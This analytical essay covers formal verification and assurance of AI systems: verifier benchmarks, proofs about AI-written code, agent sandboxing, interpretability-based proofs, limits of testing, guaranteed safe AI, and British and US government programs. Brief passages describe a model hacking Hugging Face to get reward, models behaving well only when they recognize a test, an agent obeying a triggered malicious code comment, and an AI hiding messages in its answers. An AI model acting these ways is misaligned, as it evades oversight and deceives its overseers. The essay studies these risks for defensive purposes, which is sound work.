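A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGGNet-16, but some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. It settled far fewer cases for vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters, partly because transformers use more complicated functions and partly because the benchmark's designers had removed the easy cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. That result needs confirmation because the organizers penalized ACT ten times on other benchmarks for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and the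 transformer benchmark is badly suited to exposing false proofs. Large language models are also transformers, and they have thousands of times as many parameters as VGGNet-16.

The taxiing networks have only four inputs because their designers replaced the camera with a second network. It generates the camera's view from the aircraft's position, its angle, and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. Tools can then verify this network and the steering network together. This is a clever way to work without a definition of a runway, but the proof covers only the views that the second network can generate, so if that network never generates the aircraft's shadow, the proof doesn't apply when the shadow is visible.

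Most proofs about image classifiers cover very small changes to one picture. For the vision transformers, each color value may change by 1/255 of its full range. Another benchmark covers movements of an indoor robot's camera, some as small as a hundredth of a millimeter. Proofs like these rule out some attacks and some effects of sensor noise, but they would not have caught TaxiNet's problems with shadows and early morning light, which change an image far more.

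Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them considerably less accurate. One such network in the 2026 contest classified 57% of a standard set of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35% of the set that the network's answer would withstand changes of up to 8/255. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of the same images correctly, but without any such guarantee.

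AI is also speeding up the development of verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, and it finished second in the contest, settling 3,108 cases. But a network verifier is itself a complicated program that can contain bugs. The organizers penalized eight of the 13 tools for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, received 94 of these penalties. Ladner and colleagues hope that future contests will require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Isabelle checks the proofs for seL4.

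## What can be verified in a frontier AI system

Today's network verifiers can't prove much about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because the models are far too large. But a frontier AI system also includes the ordinary software that runs the model, and the model often writes more software. Developers can also measure how often the whole system succeeds.

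Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act on its own) to speed up its payment system by skipping the fraud check on transfers under $50. A thief could then take $4,900 in a hundred transfers of $49. A good engineer would point this out before changing anything, and might suggest a daily limit.

| Target | What someone would have to specify | What proofs or tests can show today | What remains untouched |
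| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code that the agent writes | How balances may change, and which transfers need a check | That the code meets the specification for every input | Whether the company asked for the right thing |
| Software that the agent runs in | Which files, tools and accounts the agent may use | That small, carefully designed components enforce those permissions | Harmful actions that the permissions allow |
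| The network itself | Which responses are acceptable for every possible request | Narrow facts about small networks, or small parts of larger ones | The agent's judgment |
| Reliability over many tasks | What counts as a failure, and which tasks are typical | A limit on the failure rate for similar tasks | Inputs that an attacker chooses, and models that recognize a test |

### The code that the agent writes

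The company might start with this specification:

```
the total of all balances stays the same
no balance falls below zero
a transfer of $50 or more goes through only if it passes the fraud check
```

An agent could plausibly write code for this, along with a proof that covers every possible transfer. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether off-the-shelf models could write code that provably meets them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic verifier, and on 27% in the proof assistant Lean. Those results are more than a year old, and proofs have since become much cheaper to produce.

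But code that refuses every transfer also meets the three-line specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) is about AI-written code with this kind of problem. A fourth line requiring that valid transfers succeed would rule out code that refuses them all. The company still could not learn from these four lines that thieves can split up their transfers.

Real specifications have similar gaps. The Lean project reports that a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean, a proof assistant, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data (Lean, 2026). Users care most about this property, but a program that copies files without compressing them would satisfy it too. The AI's version also passed the library's test suite, which probably covers much of what the theorem leaves out.

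Specifications are easiest to get when an AI translates an existing program, because the new program only has to match the old one. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, models translated 1,276 statements from a programming textbook into Lean, and a tool generated the specifications automatically. The models produced verified translations of 97% on their own. People solved six very hard ones in about two person-days, and the models finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that people working alone would have needed almost three person-years. The payment company could use the same approach to move its system to a safer language, but not to decide what the fraud check should do, because the old program does not define the right behavior for that.

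An AI can also write the specification itself. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that study a codebase, choose which properties to specify and then prove them. The agents produced over 1,200 theorems about three real codebases with almost no human labor, and found bugs in a drone autopilot. This method is useful for finding bugs, but it provides weaker evidence that software is safe, because an agent that infers the intended behavior from the code may treat an existing mistake as intended.

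Most AI-written code has no proof of any kind. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents built in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile Linux, but in February 2026 nobody was formally verifying it.

### The software that the agent runs in

The company could give the agent a copy of the payment code and some test accounts with no real money. Separate software would hold the keys to the live system, and the agent's change would go live only after someone approved it. These rules are fairly easy to specify because they refer to files, accounts and tools, and enforcing them doesn't require understanding the neural network. The seL4 kernel can isolate an agent the way it isolated a compromised copy of Linux in HACMS.

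Amazon's Cedar, a language for access rules, applies formal methods to permissions at a higher level. Engineers test its Rust production code against a formal model in Lean. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) discusses this arrangement. Because the code is tested against the model, the proofs apply directly to the model and only indirectly to the code that customers use.

Isolation matters more for agents than for most programs because a capable agent may look for a way out. *Returning to ARC*, by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, mentions a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get reward. A frontier agent usually needs graphics processors, drivers, cloud management software and tools, and hardly any of this software is formally verified. Designers would probably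 have to treat most of it as compromised and rely on a small verified component to control what leaves the machine.

Verified limits can also cap the damage from bad judgment. Suppose an agent may issue refunds of up to $100 each and $1,000 a day in total. If the software enforces those limits correctly, refunds can't cost the company more than $1,000 a day, however badly the agent behaves. But the software can't distinguish a refund that a customer deserves from one that a scammer talked the agent into. A lower limit would reduce the possible loss but make the agent less useful.

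### The network's own behavior

To prove that the agent would object to the fraud-check change, someone would first have to define which requests deserve an objection. Proving that small input changes don't affect the output, as is done for image classifiers, wouldn't help much because slightly rewording a request can change its meaning.

A small change in wording can also change a model's output when the meaning stays roughly the same. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one word per sentence with a dictionary synonym. For 21% of the sentences, this changed the prediction of what came next by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, and newer models are probably less sensitive to such changes. But a proof would have to cover every wording.

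Some researchers hope to verify more about a network by first working out how it computes its answers, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes that field as still "largely a qualitative science". Proofs could show how much of a network's behavior an explanation accounts for.

### Proofs from a network's internals

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers, each with 8,320 parameters, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. A computer can establish this accuracy by trying all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, but with eight numbers instead of four there would be about 280 trillion.

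The researchers looked inside the networks for a shortcut and found that a network gives each input number a weight, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. Increasing a number by one makes its weight about 3.4 times as large. For the input 20, 20, 20, 21, the 21 therefore gets about 53% of the total weight, so the network should still choose it over the three 20s.

One of their proofs uses part of this explanation so that it has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and a mathematical argument extends the result to all other inputs. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation.

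| Method | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method takes about four million times less computing than the first and gives up less than five percentage points, which is a very good trade. The third method gives up another 25 points because parts of the network have small effects that nobody can explain, and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine.

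For example, a network might have 100 unexplained parts that each add or subtract 1 at random, and give a wrong answer if their total is 50 or more. This would happen less than once in three million times, but a proof based only on the size of each effect must allow for a total of 100, so it can't rule out failure. Larger networks have more parts, and Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of errors as a key obstacle.

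Proofs are still a good test of whether researchers understand a network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to small networks that had learned operations from abstract algebra. Earlier researchers had claimed to understand such networks but missed much of their structure. The paper's explanation led to useful bounds for a large share of the networks, and many of the networks where the proof failed turned out to work differently. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends formal guarantees to circuits in vision models, where a circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behavior.

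The results for language models are much narrower. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) trained a model with about 8,000 parameters to close quotation marks and brackets correctly. He proved that the circuits for both tasks gave the right answer on all 128 possible inputs for each task, and that small disturbances to the network's internal values did not change those answers.

Somani's approach did not carry over directly to a model the size of GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters. He had to replace some of the model's learned parts with short programs and adjust the connections around them. He could then verify a circuit for closing quotation marks, but only on 1,280 chosen prompts. For the very similar task of closing brackets, he found an exact circuit only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads, the parts that move information between words. His work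 with the smaller model also revealed a problem with building verified parts into a network. When he installed the programs and retrained the model in the ordinary way, it recovered its performance by routing information around them.

Ladner and Althoff tested a more common way to interpret language models: training a simpler network to imitate one part of the model and seeing which concepts it detects. In their example, a safety auditor blocks a request because the simpler network detects cultivating a pathogen. After a small change in wording, the network detects workplace culture instead, and the auditor lets the request through.

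The researchers also proved limits, one layer at a time, on how far the imitations of GPT-2 could differ from the original. Retraining one imitation with verification in mind tightened its limit by about 90%. But of the 20 strongest concepts for a sentence, only two or three provably remained among the strongest under the rewordings they considered. Verifiers still can't extend such guarantees to the whole model.

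The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants researchers to deduce estimates of a network's behavior from its structure that are at least as accurate as those from running it on random samples with the same amount of computing. Researchers can assume that unexplained effects mostly cancel out, which may avoid the worst-case problem, but unlike a proof, the resulting estimate can be wrong. In *AlgZoo*, ARC says the largest trained network it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It has not yet fully explained a network with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Gross and colleagues could prove facts about a larger network because bounding accuracy is much easier than fully explaining a network.

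*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) has since shown that ARC's approach beats sampling for a simple type of untrained network. ARC's executive director estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. AI could greatly speed up this research, as it has other mathematics. But that will help only if compact explanations exist, and nobody knows whether they do for frontier models.

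### Reliability measured over many tasks

Developers can count a system's failures even when they can't prove how it will behave. If a company tests its agent on 3,000 typical requests and sees no serious failure, it can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that the serious failure rate on similar requests is below about 1 in 1,000. This is often the best evidence available, and it may be enough for routine work where mistakes can be reversed.

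Testing a model reveals much less about how it will handle requests unlike those tested than about how it will handle similar ones. ARC's executive director points out that anyone can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated math problems, but nobody can predict that rate from how the model works. Developers therefore can't tell in advance which changes to the inputs will make it fail.

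The effect of a change in inputs depends on how much more common risky requests become. If no type of request is more than c times as common in real use as in the test, the real failure rate is at most c times the rate in the test. With c = 10, the company's limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which might still be acceptable.

An attacker can make c enormous. Suppose the agent obeys malicious instructions in a code comment, but only when they contain a phrase that appears in one in a million ordinary requests. A test of 3,000 requests has only a 0.3% chance of including it, but an attacker who discovers the phrase can make the agent fail every time. Finding the phrase may take a lot of work, but one attacker can share it with everyone else.

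*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites ChatGPT as an example of the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated it for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. People can also make a test obsolete without malice. Drivers may behave more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, so a safety record from the early years might not last.

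A model that recognizes a test causes a different problem. If the agent points out risky changes only when it thinks it is being tested, and otherwise does as it's told, adding more test requests would only give a more precise measure of how it behaves in tests. ARC's executive director writes that AI systems are already fully aware that they are being evaluated, and that a model that simply wanted to be widely deployed would try to look good in every evaluation. Awareness alone doesn't show that a model behaves worse in real use, but it makes good test results less reassuring.

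Researchers are trying to learn more from each test. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published a method in May 2026 for predicting rare failures of language models with 30 times fewer runs. If the same reduction held for the payment agent, showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about 100,000 runs instead of 3 million. ARC has also estimated rare failures from a model's internals, and the talk *Low probability estimation* reports that such methods outperform simple sampling. Both approaches reduce the amount of testing needed, but the company testing the agent would still have to know which inputs to expect.

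### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that tests aren't enough for dangerous AI systems, and propose a family of designs that they call "guaranteed safe AI". The designs have three parts:

- A world model predicts what would happen if the AI took a given action.
- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the action meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

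This approach does not require understanding the huge network that proposes the action. It could even catch the mistake in the payment example, because the verifier would reject the change if the world model included thieves who split up their transfers and the specification limited losses from fraud. But someone would have to think of those thieves, or trust an AI to include them.

### Whether a world model can be good enough

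Andrew Dickson objects to the proposal because proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Self-driving cars use formal methods for some components, but none comes with a proof that it won't crash. His main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argues that proving it can't make anything dangerous would require predicting how a new virus affects the human body, perhaps by simulating the whole body in detail.

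Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers this objection in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. She says the model doesn't have to be precise as long as it errs on the safe side. To rule out infection, for instance, it might be enough to check whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating the whole body.

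That is a good answer in principle, but the biology may still be far too hard. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that modeling biology for such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests a simpler approach in a comment on Ammann's post. Experts would draw up a list of safe DNA sequences, and a "gatekeeper" would stop the machine from making anything else. Engineers could plausibly verify this gatekeeper, but the proof would not cover biology, so safety would depend on the experts' list.

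Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will contain errors, and show how to allow for them. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that bound is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. Ammann therefore suggests verifying short periods of operation and keeping a simple backup controller ready to take over. This suits a power grid better than an agent that can send email, because a backup controller cannot undo a sent email.

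Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This is only a partial answer, because the AI's predictions might be accurate but impossible for people to inspect. A verifier that relied on them would then depend on the system it was supposed to check.

### Whether anyone can specify harm

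"Never cause harm" becomes a specification only when someone defines harm and what counts as causing it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this gets harder as systems become more general. They also warn that a simple substitute for harm may work in normal situations but fail once a capable AI optimizes for it. Dickson gives the example of a real photograph that misleads people because someone presents it out of context, which a rule against false images would allow.

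Ammann replies that designers can often specify a safe range of conditions instead of defining harm in general. A power grid operator can set limits on voltage and frequency without a theory of human welfare. She concedes that this won't work for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended, and suggests electrical grids, supply chains and research processes as better candidates. She expects many narrow applications to add up to something fairly general.

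In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of current or near-future AI when arguing that it's important. This is a fair criticism, because frontier models are valuable largely because they can handle open-ended requests in ordinary language. The payment agent falls in between. Its ledger is already a formal system, but the agent also has to work out what its employer wants and whether a customer is telling the truth.

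### What the verifier can guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. They consider the guarantees strong only at level 8 and above. Dickson criticizes advocates for expecting proofs that an AI system will never fail. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can allow some probability of harm, so the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero.

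The verifier has benefited more than any other part of the proposal since 2024, because AI has become much better at writing proofs. Making proofs easier to write doesn't make a world model more accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI will also help people write better specifications, for instance by finding cases where two candidate specifications differ, which would probably have helped the payment company.

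A dangerous AI might also hide a message or a weakness in its choice among several correct answers. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can choose only whether to give it. That could work for a calculation with a single solution, but there are many correct ways to write a payment system. She also suggests a weaker version that limits the AI's freedom to choose among correct answers.

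Dickson's most practical objection is that a buyer can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them, let alone a model that runs in someone else's data center. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, which would prevent an altered machine from passing as the original. This would turn part of the AI problem into a secure hardware problem, which is easier to specify, but buyers would still need to inspect the chips or trust their manufacturer.

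## Government funding and requirements for AI assurance

Governments already pay for research on all four targets (the code that AI writes, the software it runs in, the neural networks, and their reliability over many tasks), but their requirements cover much less. Britain's main program set out to apply mathematical safety checks to powerful AI and now mostly funds proofs about ordinary software. The Pentagon funds some assurance research, but its published demands on frontier developers are mainly about speed and freedom of use.

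| Target | Main public programs | What the money pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code that an AI writes | Safeguarded AI (Britain), PROVERS (US) | Tools that make proofs cheaper, and verified software components |
| Software that an AI runs in | Safeguarded AI, Scaling Trust (Britain) | Ways to contain AI agents, and ways for agents to verify each other's actions |
| The network itself | ANSR, CLARA, AI Forge (US) | Designs that combine learning with logic, and research on how networks work |
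| Reliability over many tasks | AI Quantified, SABER, AI Forge (US) | Theory for predicting performance, and attacks on systems that use AI |

### Safeguarded AI's original plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's civilian agency for high-risk research, published its first plan for Safeguarded AI in early 2024. The program was an attempt to build what the guaranteed safe AI proposal describes, and its director was David Dalrymple, the proposal's lead author. The program's home page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists a budget of £59 million. None of this is defense money, but ARIA cites HACMS as the program's precedent, and Kathleen Fisher, who helped run HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

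ARIA's plan had three parts. Mathematicians and engineers would build a language and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. One nonprofit would receive £18 million to train AI to use these tools. Other teams would then apply the resulting "gatekeeper", which lets an AI act only within proven limits, to problems such as running energy networks and planning clinical trials. In its notice to bidders, ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted with those of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

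ARIA also had a political aim. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann recalls that the demonstrations were supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. The HACMS managers similarly hoped that a successful demonstration would change what buyers demand.

### Two cancellations

ARIA dropped the £18 million machine-learning project in November 2025, when applications were about to close. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that four or five frontier models in a row had exceeded his expectations. He now expected AI companies to develop most of the necessary skills anyway, and thought he would probably reject every applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the project immediately, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA had already paid for a first phase, in which up to five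 teams spent three and a half months writing full proposals.

This was probably the right decision. A public agency with £18 million had little chance of keeping up with frontier developers at training models, but it could still build tools that those developers had neglected. ARIA moved the money to tooling, and the increase was larger than the £14.2 million it had originally offered for the software platform and its user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

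ARIA then cancelled the second phase of its trials in physical systems, which were meant to show that a gatekeeper is much safer than a general-purpose chat interface. ARIA says the plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be false. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Projects from the first phase could still finish. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

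In Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, Safeguarded AI has moved from safety technology to defensive technology. A gatekeeper would have limited what a powerful AI could do, whereas most of the new projects protect other software from attackers who use AI. The main exception is work on containing AI agents.

Part of the tooling still deals with neural networks. Suppose a power grid's frequency is off by x, and a controller halves the error at every step. If V = x², each step cuts V to a quarter of its value, so the error shrinks toward zero wherever it starts. V is a certificate, a small mathematical object that is easy to check even when it was hard to find. Ammann wants AI to search for certificates for systems with neural controllers, where nobody could write one by hand, and a small trusted program to check them. This could extend proofs to larger learned controllers, but someone still has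 to supply the model of the grid.

### Verified software in eight-week cycles

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), provides for three to six teams of two to four people, with £2.5–3.5 million per team. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component. An independent red team attacks it for a week, and the builders then spend a week studying the results and choosing a harder target.

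ARIA expects a team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over the roughly eight cycles between September 2026 and November 2027, that is up to about £1.6 million, or about half of a typical award. Nearly all the cost of seL4's proof was labor, so the computing budget reflects how much AI has changed formal verification.

The red team is the best feature of the design, but it has little time. The HACMS red team had six weeks per test, while ARIA's has one week in each cycle to attack every team's system. It can watch the builders work during the other weeks, and AI will make it faster, but subtle gaps in a specification may take longer to find than the schedule allows.

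By autumn ARIA was funding eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The first cycle would have ended in late October at the earliest, so it's too soon to judge the projects. The program's results so far are mostly theory, unfinished tools and the first-phase trials. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory projects at about a dozen universities and research groups, and several of those projects have finished.

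Dalrymple also hopes that frontier developers will train their models on ARIA's open-source tools. A model can pass a set of tests by cheating, but cheating a proof checker is much harder because a proof must cover every case. Training on the tools would give ARIA some influence over frontier models even though it doesn't buy them. It would also make the models better at proving things, though not necessarily more trustworthy on tasks that don't involve proofs.

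Adoption is the program's weak point, as it was for HACMS. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann admits that formal methods "remain a specialist's instrument". ARIA favors applicants who have a credible way to get their work used and introduces them to companies that run critical infrastructure, but it can't make those companies buy the result.

A second ARIA program, Scaling Trust, funds tools that let AI agents negotiate and verify each other's actions. *ARIA Scaling Trust*, a notice for applicants, mentions backing of nearly £50 million.

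### DARPA's research on guarantees for AI

DARPA's ANSR program (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning) combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning, in the hope that engineers can analyze the logical part and use it to constrain the learned part. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), drawing on Pentagon documents, lists ANSR's budget as $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million requested for 2026. The total, about $47 million, is more than twice the budget of the HACMS aircraft project. A newer program, CLARA, continues in this direction. DARPA wants systems that combine machine learning with automated reasoning and can explain their conclusions logically, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*.

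Both programs look for new designs that are easier to verify. But the Pentagon is buying large language models that were not designed for verification, so this research will help with those models only if a frontier developer adopts its ideas.

AI Quantified (AIQ) deals with existing models. DARPA's *AIQ* says current evaluation gives AI systems quizzes like those for people, though rewording a question may change a model's answer. The program aims to develop mathematics that predicts when a capability will appear and when it will fail. The method is meant to work without access to a model's internals, according to HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a copy of the official notice. This is practical for a buyer that can't inspect a proprietary model, but it gives up the information needed for proofs based on a network's internals. The software company Kitware is building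 a toolkit to test the predictions.

In 2026, a year into the program, its manager, Patrick Shafto, wrote in *Combining theory and benchmarks* that AI evaluation is almost entirely empirical, with "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment." He also sees promising routes to a theory, but for now the Pentagon can't require a guarantee of performance in deployment because nobody knows how to give one.

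DARPA's SABER program (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) extends the red-team approach of HACMS to battlefield AI. It is building a team to attack AI-enabled drones and ground vehicles using methods such as electronic warfare and misleading inputs. DARPA is unlikely to publish detailed results, since they would show enemies how to fool American systems.

### What became of the Action Plan's research call

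In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for DARPA to lead a program on AI interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, in partnership with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards. The agencies announced AI Forge ten months later.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that many AI problems important to national security get too little attention because they have no immediate commercial use. The program brought together frontier companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, who agreed on 15 research challenges. The challenges on AI control call for "strong, verifiable evidence" that a model's behavior is bounded, auditable and reliable. Universities will lead the projects, using models and computing power from the companies. The partners will revise the challenges every six months.

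AI Forge's funding looks small. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), a post on a grant-advice blog, gives the only figures, $750,000 to $3 million per project. Funding one project for each of the 15 challenges at the top of that range would cost $45 million, about as much as ANSR.

The program has also been slow to start. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the forum's website, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes in August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan. The first round of applications had closed by then. The revised research list in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* adds assurance as a fourth area and includes the question of whether people can detect emerging failures early enough to act.

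The government responded to the call with a sensible list of research problems that future buyers helped write. But DARPA (2026) describes its strategic aim as creating "viable pathways" for frontier companies to invest in this research, and does not make any contract depend on the results.

### What the Pentagon asks of frontier developers

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for military tasks. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that made the ability to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release a primary criterion for buying them. The strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. It also says that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment.

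Some rules do concern evidence. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires rigorous verification and realistic testing before these weapons are fielded, and most also need approval from senior officials. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing and security. In the published part of OpenAI's February 2026 agreement for classified networks, one clause repeats the directive's requirement for verification and testing before the military uses AI in an autonomous system. The Pentagon already had that duty, and the clause doesn't require OpenAI to make its model easier to verify.

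Most of the contract text is secret, so some payments may well depend on test results. But there is no public evidence that any payment depends on a proof, a model that outsiders can inspect, or a measured failure rate.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the department cares more about freedom of use than about keeping a leading supplier. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the company refused to drop these limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to make them more reliable. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful missions its product may serve, and would probably have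 objected even to limits on perfectly reliable models. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of how much the Pentagon would pay for reliability.

The British government doesn't ask for much more. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists what the country's rules for frontier AI lack, including statutory powers to access models, independent verification of safety claims, and safety evidence before release. In December 2026 the government announced the first two awards under a scheme for buying British AI. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026) reports £3.1 million for AI that can adapt to difficult frontline conditions and £2 million for making models cheaper to run.

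### Whether military buyers will pay for predictability

Officers have good reasons to want predictable AI. A drone that misreads a scene can kill the people it is supposed to protect, and an enemy will search for inputs that make it do so. The agencies that helped choose AI Forge's challenges seem to agree. Ammann also points out that a lack of trust does harm even when nothing goes wrong, because organizations don't adopt systems that would have helped them. Money spent on an AI system is wasted if commanders won't use it, so spending on assurance could pay for itself.

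Officials also seem to be starting to expect more from suppliers. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took that position in June 2026. Two months later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret talks on safety measures, in which companies offered ideas in order to keep their federal contracts. This is the closest thing yet to state demand for AI safety. The Orange Book, despite its faults, specified what vendors should build, but a company can't design a product years ahead to meet requirements that officials negotiate in private and may change.

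The Pentagon, however, is seeking far more money for AI weapons and infrastructure than ANSR receives. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said that funding for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group would rise from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes her as saying that AI targeting was entering autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate." The Pentagon also requested $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. Congress may not approve all of this money, and weapons usually cost more than research, but ANSR's entire four-year budget is about 1% of the infrastructure request and less than a thousandth of the autonomous warfare request.

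Competition tightens the deadlines. If officials believe that China will field a system next year, a two-year assurance program looks like a way to fall behind, and the official who insists on it takes the blame for the delay. Buyers waived their Orange Book requirements for less pressing reasons.

On the evidence of 2025 and 2026, the second view better describes the Pentagon's buying, and the first describes only its research. The 30-day target could bring the two closer. A buyer that wants each new model within a month has little use for traditional certification, which can take more than a year, but it might pay for evidence that comes with the model and can be checked by a machine in hours. Suppliers could start providing such evidence now for the code that a model writes and the software that contains the model.

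## Whether state demand would change developers' choices

Governments will get verifiable AI from private companies only if those companies have a reason to supply it. A developer that cares only about money will invest in assurance if

```
S + C + G > W + D
```

Here S is the profit from state sales that depend on the assurance, C is any extra profit from other customers, and G is any subsidy. W is the cost of the work, and D is what the developer loses by releasing its product later.

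S counts only the sales the developer would lose without the assurance. If a ministry buys the same models with or without evidence about them, S is zero, however much the ministry spends. W excludes money the developer has already spent, because the developer can't recover it in either case.

### Three older cases

DEC had done most of the work on its security kernel when it cancelled the product in 1990, so W was only the cost of finishing it. After years of delay, the company expected too few military and civilian sales to cover even that. The project would have been harder to justify at the start, when W was the full cost of development. LOCK, the comparable NSA project, took about 120 person-years, or $24 million at the rate of $200,000 a year used above for seL4. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of its top-rated machines. At that volume, a supplier would need a profit of more than $800,000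 on each machine to recover a cost like LOCK's.

DARPA paid for the work in HACMS, including $18 million for the aircraft team. The vehicles were test platforms, so their makers lost little from delays. G was enough reason to invest even with S and C at zero, but it disappeared when the grants ended.

Avionics companies face a different calculation because they can't sell a flight computer without certification. Suppose a company expects $100 million in profit from a new flight computer, and the evidence for certification costs $30 million. S is the full $100 million, so the company pays. If the same evidence earned only an optional rating that attracted 5% more customers, which was the most that Honeywell's marketing staff expected from a proof, S would be $5 million and the company would drop the work.

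Certification also reduces D, because competitors have to wait for approval too. But it gives a manufacturer no reason to do more than the regulator asks, unless the extra work saves money, for example when a proof replaces some of the tests that DO-178C requires.

### The numbers for frontier AI

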